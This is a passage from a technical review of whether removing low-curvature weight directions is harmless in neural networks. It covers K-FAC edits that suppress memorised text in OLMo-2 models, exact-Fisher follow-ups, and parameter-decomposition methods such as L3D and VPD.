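K-FAC covers the first two terms separately but omits the last one, which is non-zero only if both matrices change. Suppose s = r = 0.1 and removing components raises both to 1, which can happen if the removed components were cancelling others that stay. Editing either matrix alone changes the output by 0.09, for a squared error of 0.0081, which the estimate predicts exactly. Adding the two estimates gives 0.016 for editing both matrices, but the actual squared error is 0.98, about 60 times higher. Including the missing curvature block between P and U would raise the estimate only to 0.032.

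For a smaller change, K-FAC can also be too low, because it leaves out the block between the matrices. If s = r = 1 and the edit reduces both by 30%, the separate estimates add up to 0.18, but the real squared error is 0.26. Including the missing block gives the full quadratic estimate, 0.36, which is too high.

Hong and colleagues give a simple example of the same effect across layers. In the two-layer network w₂·ReLU(w₁x), the second derivative of the output with respect to either weight alone is zero, but the mixed derivative is not. So if we edit only one layer of a plain ReLU network and no neuron crosses its threshold, the vector q from the section on the quartic term is zero and the estimate is exact. Editing several layers together usually makes q non-zero. In a language model, attention, normalisation and smooth activation functions can make q non-zero even when we edit a single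 matrix.

The same Goodfire researchers also edited the up and down projections in the first and last layers of an image classifier. The down projection takes its input directly from the up projection, so the guarantee for zeros of the down projection's A already fails within one layer.

### What the edits removed

The language models were OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-2 1B, whose training data are public. For the 7B model, the researchers collected 1,000 passages from the training corpus, Dolma, for which the model correctly predicted each of the next 48 tokens. They used half the passages to choose settings and the other half for testing. A second test set contained 512 historical quotes whose last eight tokens the model could complete. Strict recitation counts a passage only if the model reproduces every token.

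The best setting for the 7B model kept 60% of the curvature. The baselines were BalancedSubnet, which trains a mask over the MLP weights to raise the loss on a list of memorised passages, and truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), which keeps only a matrix's largest singular components and uses neither data nor curvature.

| Model | Edit | Recites training text | Recites quotes | Perplexity on other text |
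|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B | K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B | SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 7B | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 1B | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B | K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B | SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
| 1B | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The K-FAC edit raised the 7B model's perplexity by 20%, an increase of 0.18 in the average loss per token. The model is noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but some increase is consistent with the method, because the edit deletes pairs that hold up to 40% of the total curvature, and most of those pairs have small but nonzero products.

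The K-FAC edit suppressed the quotes far better than BalancedSubnet did, even though BalancedSubnet had a list of passages to forget. But on the 7B model, the SVD edit did almost as well as K-FAC at a slightly lower perplexity. The two edits used different layers and settings, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the result weakens the case that curvature in particular identifies the memorised text in that model. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the image classifier and on the quotes in the 1B model.

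That classifier was ViT-Base, a vision transformer trained on images, 10% of which had random labels. The edit kept 75% of the curvature in the chosen matrices. Afterward, the model predicted the random label for 3.5% of the randomly labeled images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The SVD edit also reduced predictions of the random labels to 3.5%, but the model predicted the correct label for only 58.9% of those images, and accuracy on new images rose only to 67.8%.

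The edit does not completely erase memorised text. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompts, the average recited length rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They also needed known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, although ranking the components by curvature requires no labels.

Other abilities suffered to very different degrees. The ranges below give accuracy after the edit as a share of the original 7B model's accuracy.

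| Ability | Accuracy kept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions, 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article, 76.0% to 72.0% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% | TriviaQA without an article, 78.0% to 64.8% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems, 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Recitation | 3–16% | Passages from Dolma, 99.9% to 3.4% |

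Some individual tasks fell outside these ranges. Accuracy on multi-step arithmetic dropped from 29.2% to 11.6%, or 40% of the original. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same chain of reasoning as the original model and found the correct numbers, 20, 80 and 160, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. Scores on computer science questions stayed at about 26%, while those on mathematics questions from the same benchmark fell from 23.4% to 15.8%.

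### Rare use or a vanishing quadratic term

Merullo and colleagues explain the drops in performance by how often the network uses each direction. If only a few examples use a direction, the loss may curve steeply along it for those examples, but the average curvature over all the data is small. Curvature adds up along directions that many examples share. Recitation relies on directions specific to one passage, and the researchers suggest that arithmetic and factual recall rely on similarly specialised ones.

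Another explanation is that the loss on the affected examples has little or no curvature along the removed components, and rises only at fourth order or once a neuron crosses a threshold. The two explanations make different predictions:

| | Rare use | Vanishing quadratic term |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature on an affected example | High | Zero or close to it |
| Quadratic estimate for that example | Roughly right | Far too low |
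| Quadratic estimate for the average loss | Roughly right | Too low |

Suppose a component matters for 100 tokens in a million, and removing it raises the loss on each of them by 5. The average loss rises by 0.0005 under both explanations. The quadratic estimate is also about 0.0005 under the rare-use explanation, but almost zero under the other. To tell the two apart, we have to compare the measured increase in average loss with the estimate.

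Rare use also cannot explain an exact zero, because the behavioural Hessian is zero along a direction only if every example in the sample has zero curvature there. If only one token in 20 million uses a direction, the average curvature along it is still a twenty-millionth of that token's curvature.

A flat direction doesn't imply that perturbing those weights changes the loss for very few examples, contrary to what Goodfire writes. Low average curvature can come from a few examples with high curvature or from many with a little. Removal is also a large enough perturbation that the loss can change even on examples with no curvature.

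The best evidence in the language-model results that the removed components are rarely used comes from comparing common and rare facts. On a set of 26 factual relations, the edited model's accuracy changed by only a few points for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original for the least common, such as a company's chief executive. Higher-order terms alone give no reason to expect this pattern. The frequency ordering is approximate because it comes from results for an earlier OLMo model trained on different data.

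The researchers also measured how strongly each task activates the components in the edited layers. Memorised passages activated the low-curvature half about 1.6 times as strongly as questions that came with their source text did, and arithmetic also activated that half more strongly than ordinary text did. This fits the rare-use explanation and the other one equally well, because removing a component changes nothing unless the input activates it.

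Merullo and colleagues rely on earlier studies for their claim that memorised examples have high curvature individually, and several of those studies measured curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights. They consider the difference unimportant for their point, but it matters for choosing between these explanations, because a prediction can change sharply when we alter the image without curving steeply along the weights that an edit removes. The near-certain token above is a counterexample to the general rule, since its loss has very little curvature in the weights, yet a removal can raise it a great deal.

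K-FAC's curvature estimate, γᵢαⱼ, can itself be wrong in a way that resembles both explanations. Suppose (v·a)² and (u·g)² both equal 100 on the same 1% of tokens and zero on the rest. Each has a mean of 1, so K-FAC's curvature is 1, but the exact curvature is 100. In general, if activations and gradients are large together on a fraction p of tokens, K-FAC underestimates the curvature by a factor of 1/p. Hong and colleagues point out that K-FAC cannot represent this kind of coupling. Removing a component that only rare tokens use would then raise the average loss by much more than K-FAC predicts, although the exact quadratic estimate could still be right.

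Their experiments suggest that this error is substantial. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, tested how well different curvature approximations trace predictions back to training examples, and found that most of the error came from K-FAC's eigenvalues. A variant called EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue γᵢαⱼ with the measured mean of (uᵢ·g)²(vⱼ·a)². Using it would remove the factor of 1/p and make it more informative to compare the predicted and actual effects of removal on the loss.

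The Goodfire researchers report accuracy, perplexity and activation strength for their language models. These measures therefore don't settle whether rare use or higher-order terms are the better explanation. Rare use explains the pattern across facts well, but higher-order terms could still contribute a lot, particularly for recitation, where the model is usually close to certain.

### Follow-up work with the exact Fisher matrix

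Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the experiment on small networks without K-FAC. They trained ResNet-20, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and computed the exact Fisher matrix of each layer. They kept only the part of a layer's weights along the matrix's top k eigenvectors. Using the exact matrix removes the errors from K-FAC's independence assumption, and because they mostly edited one layer at a time, the missing blocks between layers matter less.

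One version of the experiment added 500 images of random noise with random labels, 1% of the training set, which the network could fit only by memorising them. With about 45 eigenvectors kept in the first layer, accuracy on ordinary images was close to its maximum, but the network classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, accuracy on ordinary and noise images rose together as more eigenvectors were kept, so no cutoff separated them. The separation in the first layer cannot be an artefact of K-FAC's factorisation.

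They also measured how many examples contribute to each eigenvector, which is a direct test of rare use. If example i contributes cᵢ to the curvature along an eigenvector, its participation ratio is

(Σ cᵢ)² / (n · Σ cᵢ²).

The ratio equals 1 if all n examples contribute equally and 1/n if only one does. In the first layer of the network trained with noise images, it fell by about a factor of ten from the top of the spectrum to the bottom. Ordinary images dominated the top and noise images dominated the bottom, as expected if the low-curvature components are rarely used.

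When they instead gave 10% of the ordinary images wrong labels, mislabelled and correctly labelled images contributed in a constant proportion across the spectrum. Keeping only the top eigenvectors in some layers still reduced the network's accuracy on the wrong labels more than its overall accuracy, and it recovered part of the true labels. So rare use by the memorised examples does not explain this case, at least in the simple form where those examples make up the low end of the spectrum. The ViT-Base experiment also used wrong labels, though in a different architecture. The separation also depended on the data used to compute the Fisher matrix. In a late convolutional layer, it was clear when they used only correctly labelled images and weaker when they included the mislabelled ones.

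In a second test, Bernstein and colleagues used the Fisher matrix of a single image to find its steepest directions, removed the part of the weights along them, and checked whether the network still classified the image correctly. The network misclassified noise images more often than ordinary ones, and the gap grew with the number of directions removed. Curvature on individual examples therefore identifies weights that memorised images depend on. But removing nine directions for one noise image also lowered the accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while the accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%. The noise images must therefore share some of their weight directions, so the network does not store each one entirely separately.

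Their theoretical model shows that higher-order terms are unnecessary for the basic effect. A linear model predicts labels from r informative features and a "barcode" of d random numbers that carries no information about the true label. Some training labels are wrong, and the fitted barcode weights partly memorise the errors. Removing these weights after training lowers the expected squared error on clean data by

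(total variance of the label noise) · d/(n − r − d − 1),

where n is the number of training examples. With n = 1,000, r = 10 and d = 100, this is about 11% of the noise variance. The outputs are linear in the weights and the loss is squared error, so the quadratic estimate of the behavioural loss is exact at any distance. Every example has a barcode, so these directions are not rarely used either. If the informative features vary more than the barcode, the barcode directions have the lower curvature and a cut by curvature removes them.

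The same linear model shows how such an edit can damage useful abilities even when the Hessian is accurate. With these numbers, an informative feature whose variance is below about 1.32 times that of a barcode feature no longer has its own eigenvector and mixes with the barcode directions. Removing the low end of the spectrum then deletes part of the useful signal along with the noise. Some of the arithmetic and factual losses in the language models could have this cause, but a linear model can't establish that.

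They also found in small transformers that the benefit depends on the layer. They trained a three-block network to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. The network first generalised to new rules and later overfitted to the ones in its training set. Keeping only the top Fisher directions in the second block's MLP recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules but reduced performance on the memorised ones. In every other layer the same edit made both worse, so low curvature alone did not identify memorisation there.

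Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they use a local measure to choose a large change to the parameters. They suggest that this change may still alter the network's function only slightly, since many models have directions in which even big parameter changes have little effect. They leave that possibility to future work.

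## Hessian eigenbases, gradient decompositions and learned ablations

K-FAC editing ranks components by approximate curvature and deletes the lowest-ranked ones. Other methods use exact curvature, gradients or actual ablations to decide which parts of the weights matter. In each method, a different step can produce a zero that wrongly suggests part of the weights doesn't matter. Some of the experiments measure the loss far enough from θ* to reveal this error.

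### Keeping the steepest eigenvectors

In their teacher–student experiments, Matveev and colleagues kept the steepest eigenvectors of the exact behavioural Hessian and ran the network that remained. Starting from a reference point θ_ref, they set

θ̂ₖ = θ_ref + Πₖ(θ* − θ_ref),

where Πₖ projects a vector onto the top k eigenvectors. The behavioural recovery rank is the smallest k at which this network performs well enough. The Hessian decides which directions to keep, but the performance comes from running the network, so a misleading zero shows up as a worse score. The method always removes the directions with zero curvature, because they come last in the order.

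The teacher was a random ReLU network with ten inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten outputs, and students with 3 to 20 hidden neurons learned to copy it from 2,048 examples. θ_ref was zero, so leaving out an eigenvector set the weights' component along it to zero. As reported in the first section, the rank grows much more slowly once the student is wider than the teacher. Matveev and colleagues estimated from a fit that the growth slows at 9.5 neurons, with a 90% interval from 8.6 to 11.3. Removing most of the directions that surplus neurons add therefore raises the loss only a little, even though the weights move all the way to zero along them. This is good evidence that low curvature usually means a small rise in loss on removal in these networks.

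Their comparison of the quadratic estimate with the real loss shows where this stops holding. The two were of the same order when k was near the recovery rank, but the estimate was too high at small k. The way ReLU networks scale can account for much of that overestimate. In a network with two weight layers, multiplying all the weights by t multiplies the output by t², apart from the output bias, which scales with t. Ignoring that bias and differentiating t²f at t = 1 gives Jθ* = 2f, so the quadratic estimate for removing every weight is 4·mean‖f‖². The real loss is only mean‖f‖², because a network with no weights outputs zero. The crossover formula gives the same ratio of real loss to estimate, since JΔ = −2f and q = 2f give t_c = 2 and (1 − ½)² = ¼. With three weight layers, the estimate would be nine times the real loss.

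Hessian eigenvalues that are exactly zero may contribute to the underestimate at large k in students wider than the teacher. All the kept eigenvectors are perpendicular to the directions that rescale a ReLU neuron, so those directions are always among the ones removed. If a neuron's incoming weight vector is twice as long as its outgoing one, removing the rescaling direction alone cuts the neuron's contribution to 64% of its original size.

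At tight tolerances, such as a mean squared error of 0.01, some students missed the target even when every eigenvector with an eigenvalue at least a millionth of the largest, λ₁, was kept. Matveev and colleagues leave these seeds out of the averages and note that the reported rank may then be too low. If c is the discarded part of the weights, the quadratic estimate of the loss from discarding it is at most ½·10⁻⁶·λ₁‖c‖². The tiny curvatures in the discarded directions could therefore produce a loss of 0.01 only if λ₁‖c‖² were at least about 20,000. If it is much smaller in these students, higher-order terms must cause the failure.

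Matveev and colleagues caution that the Hessian describes the loss only near θ*, while θ̂ₖ for small k can lie far from θ*. Two networks that compute the same function can also have different recovery ranks, because rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the Hessian.

They repeated the experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using classifiers with two hidden layers of 32 to 160 neurons each. Even with such small networks, the runs took about 150 GPU-hours. Accuracy with the top 12,000 eigenvectors stayed slightly below the final values of 95.3% to 97.1%, so they measured the rank at accuracies up to 92%, close to what a linear classifier reaches. The rank grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

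The MNIST runs provide little evidence about whether removing directions of zero curvature hurts the network. The 12,000 eigenvectors span 45% of weight space in the narrowest network and 8% in the widest, and all of them have eigenvalues above a millionth of λ₁. The missing accuracy may come from other directions with positive curvature beyond those 12,000. Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in the outputs that leave the top class the same. θ_ref was the random initial weights, so dropping a direction reset the weights along it to their initial values rather than to zero.

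### Ranking by curvature or by predicted cost

The order in which a method discards directions matters as much as their curvatures. Let λⱼ be the eigenvalue of eigenvector vⱼ, and let aⱼ be the component of θ* − θ_ref along vⱼ. Under the quadratic model, dropping vⱼ changes the loss by ½λⱼaⱼ². Because the eigenvectors diagonalise H, these changes add up without cross terms, so the best k directions to keep under this model are those with the largest λⱼaⱼ².

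Sorting by λⱼ alone can give a different order than sorting by the predicted loss increase, ½λⱼaⱼ². If one direction has λ = 4 and a = 0.1, and another has λ = 1 and a = 3, removing each is predicted to raise the loss by 0.02 and 4.5 respectively. Pruning by eigenvalue would keep the first direction over the second. The K-FAC edit also ranks components by eigenvalue.

When Matveev and colleagues sorted the student networks' directions by λⱼaⱼ², the recovery rank fell by roughly half. They measured the rank by running the networks, so this result supports the quadratic model, whose predicted loss increases were more useful than curvature alone, even for long moves. They still use the eigenvalue order for their main definition, partly because eigenvalues depend only on the trained weights and the data, whereas λⱼaⱼ² also depends on the choice of reference point. The other reason is that sorting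 by λⱼaⱼ² requires all the relevant eigenvectors, not just the leading ones.

Neither order helps with a misleading zero, because λⱼaⱼ² is zero whenever λⱼ is, however large aⱼ may be. Nor can we repair the score by adding a quartic cost for each direction. For a set of degenerate directions, the quartic term is

¼·mean‖Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼqᵢⱼ‖²,

where qᵢⱼ is the mixed second derivative of the outputs along vᵢ and vⱼ. The sum is inside the square, so the cost of dropping one direction depends on which others we have already dropped. In the example of two layers that each correct the same error, the derivatives of each layer with itself, q₁₁ and q₂₂, are zero and only the mixed one, q₁₂, is not. Each weight scores zero separately, but dropping both costs 1. A complete quartic score for 400 degenerate directions would need 80,200 such derivatives for every output and input.

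The freedom that the recovery rank measures also does not let us delete parts of the network. Matveev and colleagues pruned the same students by three standard methods: removing the smallest weights, removing whole neurons, and Optimal Brain Damage with the behavioural Hessian. As students grew wider than the teacher, all three methods had to keep more parameters, while the recovery rank grew only slowly. When they refitted the output weights by least squares after each removal, the number of parameters kept under neuron removal stopped growing with width. Refitting, unlike ablation, lets the remaining weights compensate.

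### The interaction basis

Each Hessian eigenvector has one entry for every parameter in the network, so computing many of them is impractical for large models. Bushnaq and colleagues proposed an alternative that takes less computation, the interaction basis, which describes a network layer by layer and drops directions in the activations instead of the weights.

They approximate the Hessian with the same independence assumptions as K-FAC. For a layer with activations a, they compute K-FAC's matrix A and a second matrix M, which is the mean of BᵀB, where B contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to a. They rescale the activations so that A becomes the identity, dropping any direction in which A is zero. They then rotate to the eigenvectors of M and drop any direction in which M is zero.

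Directions where A is zero carry no activity on the data, so dropping them has no effect on that data. Dropping a direction where M is zero can still do harm. Suppose a later part of the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − h), as in the earlier threshold example, from an activation h that lies between 2 and 4 on every input. M is then zero along h, but setting h to zero changes the output from 1 to 0. Holding h at its average of about 3 would leave the output at 1, so the harm depends on what replaces the dropped activation.

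The interaction basis has one clear advantage over Hessian eigenvectors. If we apply an invertible linear transformation to a layer's activations and undo it in the next weight matrix, the basis stays the same up to the signs of its vectors, as long as M has no repeated eigenvalues. Rescaling a ReLU neuron is one such transformation, so two networks that differ only by rescaled neurons have the same interaction basis but can have different Hessian eigenvectors.

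It doesn't remove the freedom that comes from neurons that are on for exactly the same inputs. The same freedom arises in attention layers when two heads attend to the same positions on every input, because part of either head's computation can be moved to the other. With an internal dimension of 64, a matching pair has 8,192 free directions in addition to those that every head has. Removing them requires a separate change of basis within each group of matching neurons or heads. Bushnaq and colleagues give a construction for exact matches but call it cumbersome to extend to approximate ones.

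A variant, the local interaction basis, replaces the derivatives of the final outputs with derivatives of the next layer. In a network without nonlinearities, it reduces each weight matrix to its singular value decomposition, so each basis vector interacts with just one in the next layer. This is the case in which the method provably works, but the outputs are linear in any layer's activations, so a zero in M can't be misleading there.

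*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) tested this variant. In small networks trained on modular addition and on CIFAR-10, the method isolated the features that matter for later computation, and the researchers could interpret them. It worked poorly on two language models, TinyStories-1M and GPT-2 small. Interactions were sometimes sparser than with principal component analysis, but they were still fairly dense, and the features were no easier to interpret. These results don't show whether zeros in M did any damage. A complete set of perpendicular directions may be the wrong description of a language model, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a better one might need more basis vectors than dimensions.

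### Decomposing the gradient between two outputs

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces L3D, a method that decomposes gradients. The behavioural loss has zero gradient at θ*, so L3D uses the network's output on another randomly chosen input, y_r, as a reference for each input x. It computes the gradient, with respect to the weights, of a measure of the difference between f(x) and y_r. It then learns a set of low-rank directions in weight space, called subnetworks, so that a few of them are enough to reconstruct the gradient for any pair of inputs.

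For a squared difference, the gradient is 2Jᵀ(f(x) − y_r). Its component along a direction Δ is 2(f(x) − y_r)ᵀJΔ, which is zero for every reference if JΔ = 0. L3D therefore misses the same directions as the behavioural Hessian. Chrisman and colleagues hope that random references average out the effects of a non-convex loss, but averaging cannot make this component non-zero, because every gradient uses J at the same weights.

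L3D handles rarely used directions better than the Hessian does. It reconstructs the gradient for each input separately, so a direction that matters for one input in a million appears at full size on that input. The choice of reference may also help when the model is nearly certain of its answer. For models that output probabilities, Chrisman and colleagues use a KL divergence between output and reference. If the reference comes first, the gradient with respect to the logits is p − p_r, where p and p_r are the output and reference probabilities. This gradient stays large when the model is certain, unless the reference gives the same answer. If the output comes first, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain.

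Their hardest test was a network with four hidden layers of ten GELU neurons that had learned to square each of five inputs, few of which were active at once. L3D split the network into five subnetworks, each of which traced one input to its square, with a reconstruction error of 32%. The researchers attribute much of this error to a setting that allowed only half a subnetwork per sample on average, and the error fell when they used more subnetworks. The error measures how well the subnetworks rebuild local gradients, so it doesn't measure how the network behaves further from θ*.

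A second experiment does provide evidence on that. They moved the weights along one subnetwork at a time and recorded how the outputs changed. The output matching that subnetwork changed far more than the others. Larger moves began to change the other outputs too, but the matching output still changed much more. Moving along two subnetworks at once mostly changed their two outputs independently.

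When an input is inactive, the derivative of the outputs along its subnetwork should be close to zero. Moving the weights along that subnetwork still changed the outputs on unrelated samples, though only slightly in this network, so a near-zero derivative does not rule out an effect at larger distances. The experiment is not an ablation, because L3D's subnetworks are directions that need not add up to the weights, and no particular distance corresponds to removing one. In a simpler linear autoencoder with a ReLU at the output, the researchers could switch off a feature's computation by moving far enough, but they say this is harder in more complex networks.

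### Does degeneracy make local attribution safer?

Chrisman and colleagues suspect that local attribution works as well as it does because large models have more parameters than they need. They suggest that more degeneracy near the minimum makes local estimates less likely to fail as the weights move. They cite the success of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how replacing some of a model's activations would change its output.

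The redundant-path example supports the opposite conclusion. With a single weight, f = a at a = 1, the quadratic estimate of the loss from removing it is 1, which is correct. Adding the redundant second layer makes the network more degenerate, because the Hessian loses its only non-zero eigenvalue. The estimate for removing all the weights then falls to zero, but the real loss is still 1.

Other kinds of degeneracy fit the first view. If we add weights that read input directions with no activity, the estimates for the original weights stay as accurate as before, and the estimates for the new weights are exactly right. Whether extra parameters make attribution safer therefore depends on whether they are unused or duplicate the work of other weights. The underestimate in Matveev and colleagues' wider students is some evidence, from a small comparison, that surplus width can make estimates of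 zero less reliable.

Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that local attribution might fail in highly non-convex directions. They propose measuring this by studying what their decompositions fail to reconstruct. That would reveal gradients that the learned subnetworks don't capture, but a degenerate direction contributes nothing to the gradient, so it would not affect the reconstruction error.

### From gradient attributions to learned ablations

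Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD, 2025) splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate which components matter, then runs the network with only the top-scoring ones and compares the outputs. Deleting a needed component raises the loss in this forward pass, but the gradient scores determine which components are deleted. In the redundant-path example, the gradient with respect to both weights is zero, so any component made of those two weights scores zero, however the method splits them. If deleting such a component raises the loss, the scores still can't be used to identify it.

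Later versions choose the components differently. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD, 2025) trains a separate neural network to predict which components each input needs, and tests the predictions with random ablations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible and called the result adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). They describe SPD as more scalable than APD. They also point to a known fault of gradient attributions, which underestimate the effect of an ablation that acts through an attention head with a saturated softmax. (They still use gradient attributions to draw diagrams of how their components influence each other.)

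VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. For every subcomponent and every token, a prediction network outputs an importance g between 0 and 1. VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m, which can take any value from g to 1, and runs the model. If g is 0, the mask can delete the subcomponent fully, partly or not at all. Training penalises changes in the model's predictions under these masks. It also penalises large values of g, to minimise the number of subcomponents marked as necessary.

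The output has to stay the same for every combination of allowed masks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues justify this strict requirement with the example of two components that cancel each other. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, but deleting either one alone does not, so testing only the deletion of all supposedly unnecessary components together would wrongly class both as unnecessary. Such a test would even accept a decomposition with one invented component for each training input, which reproduces the output on that input but has nothing to do with how the network works.

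Redundant paths fail in the opposite way, because deleting either one is harmless but deleting both is not. Random masks detect this too. If both weights in f = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) have g = 0, the loss under masks m_a and m_b is (1 − m_a)²(1 − m_b)². Its average over uniform random masks is 1/9, and its worst case, with both masks at zero, is 1. The loss disappears if either importance rises to 1. Training on this loss therefore favors marking one of the two weights as necessary, an incentive that the Hessian, the gradient and ablations of single weights don't provide.

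Each subcomponent lies in a single weight matrix, which rules out another source of misleading zeros. The valley ab = 1 is degenerate only along a direction that changes both weights. A change to a alone has a non-zero derivative if b is not zero. The problem could return if we grouped subcomponents from several matrices, as VPD does in an optional later step, and ranked the groups by curvature.

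### Results on a 67-million-parameter language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with about 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large text dataset, and decomposed its 24 weight matrices other than the embeddings. Of the 38,912 available subcomponents, 9,972 remained in use, and an average token needed 205 of them, or 2.1%. The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts the next token under different masks, with the remainder left out. The last column gives the share of the original training computation needed to train a model that predicts equally well.

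| Masks | Cross-entropy | Training computation matched |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Every mask at its lowest allowed value, g | 2.99 | 9.4% |

These figures give a rough check on how the loss grows with distance. Compared with keeping every subcomponent, random masks raise the loss by 0.12 and the lowest masks by 0.27, a ratio of 0.44. If the loss were quadratic and the subcomponents didn't interact, the ratio would be 1/3, because the average square of a random fraction between 0 and 1 is 1/3. With quartic growth it would be 1/5. So the loss from removing these subcomponents doesn't, on average, grow faster than a quadratic. The check is imprecise, since cross-entropy on real text isn't the behavioural loss and interactions between subcomponents also change the ratio. VPD also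 trained the decomposition to withstand such masks, so the result doesn't show that other ways of splitting the weights would behave as well.

The worst masks have a much larger effect. To find them, the researchers repeatedly adjusted the masks to increase the KL divergence from the original model, keeping each mask within its allowed range.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
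|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The model's vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, so a uniform guess would have a divergence of at most 10.8 from its predictions. After 160 steps, the masked model's divergence is far higher, so it must be giving almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original model. Yet the search could fully delete only subcomponents that the prediction network had marked as unnecessary. Some combinations of subcomponents that look individually unimportant therefore matter a great deal.

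This does not show that the model contains many redundant paths. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues note that a search can also exploit small interference from circuits that are inactive on an input, and they give a theoretical example in which this would make a reasonable decomposition fail. Subcomponents that cancel each other are another possible explanation. To tell these cases apart, we would have to check whether the masks that the search found do damage through a few subcomponents that do the same job or through thousands of small contributions.

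### What the sampled masks can still miss

Random masks become less effective as redundancy grows. If n layers in sequence could each correct the same error, the average loss under uniform random masks is (1/3)ⁿ. This is 0.037 for three layers and about 0.00002 for ten, although deleting all ten still gives a loss of 1. With a penalty on importance, training on random masks alone would probably mark all ten as unnecessary. The adversarial search can reach the worst case because the gradient pushes every mask down whenever all of them are below 1.

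The search also relies on gradients, so it can stall. If it started with all masks at 1 in this example, the gradient would be zero and it wouldn't move. Thresholds cause the same difficulty over a wider region. In the ReLU example from the section on network structures, two weights of 1.5 keep a neuron off, and the output changes only if m_a + m_b falls below 2/3. Uniform random masks satisfy this 22% of the time. A search that starts from any of the other 78% gets a gradient of exactly zero and stays there. The search is still much better than the Hessian at θ* because its gradients come from many different points, but a zero gradient at one of those points can be misleading in the same way.

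The measured damage is also only a lower bound. The divergence was still rising at 320 steps, and the search used the same underlying mask settings across a batch of 128 sequences of 512 tokens. Separate masks for each input could do at least as much damage. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues call their search procedure relatively primitive and expect that a better one is possible. They suggest concentrating the search on directions more likely to do damage, such as the sums of subcomponents that are necessary for other inputs in the same batch.

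Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, only for a decomposition that withstands the ablations someone would actually perform when studying or editing the model. This leaves open how many of the remaining failures come from degenerate directions. A preliminary analysis suggests that subcomponents interact more simply inside the model's neurons than they would in the worst case. They speculate that training causes this, because many subcomponents are unlikely to be removable in any combination if many of them interact. If that is right, VPD would tend to produce components with small mixed second derivatives qᵢⱼ between them, which is the condition under which the loss increases predicted for removing each component separately add up correctly.

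## Testing whether a predicted zero is real

When a method gives a component a quadratic estimate near zero, we can test the estimate by removing the component, running the network once on a batch of inputs and measuring the actual loss, L(1). This shows whether the zero is real for that component and those inputs. Five further checks help explain why a wrong estimate was wrong and show whether a harmless removal stays harmless once other components are also removed.

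| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the step | A component and a fixed batch | The power with which the loss grows | One forward pass per step length |
| Second derivative of the outputs | A component and a batch | The quartic term and the crossover distance | A few forward passes |
| Joint ablation | Several components with estimates near zero | The loss from removing them together | One forward pass per combination |
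| Rescaling | The weights and a rescaling that keeps the function | Whether the method still removes the same things at the same cost | One rerun of the method per rescaling |
| Sampling nearby weights | The weights, a loss scale and a pull towards θ* | How the losses on different inputs vary together | Thousands of training steps, plus a pass over all test inputs per sample |

### Halving the step

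We measure L(t) at t = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and divide each loss by the next. If the loss grows as tᵖ, the ratio is 2ᵖ, so it is 4 for a quadratic loss, 16 for a quartic one and 64 for a sixth power. For the one-weight loss 0.01w² + w⁴, with a component of length 1:

| Step t | Loss | Ratio to the loss at half the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 15.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.065 | 14.3 |
| 1/4 | 0.00453 | 11.3 |
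| 1/8 | 0.000400 | 7.4 |
| 1/16 | 0.0000543 | 5.1 |
| 1/32 | 0.0000107 | 4.3 |

The ratio falls towards 4 as the quadratic term begins to dominate. When only these two terms matter, the ratio is exactly 6.4 if the longer step equals the crossover distance. Here the crossover is at 0.1, and the ratio passes 6.4 between t = 1/8 and t = 1/16.

Dividing L(t) by t² at the shortest steps gives an independent check on the quadratic estimate. At t = 1/32 the quotient is 0.011, close to the correct 0.01. If the quotient settles far above the estimate while the ratios stay near 4, the curvature estimate was wrong, for instance because of K-FAC's independence assumption. If it settles at the estimate but the ratios are near 16 at long steps, higher-order terms are responsible. This comparison would help decide between the two explanations of the damage from Goodfire's edits.

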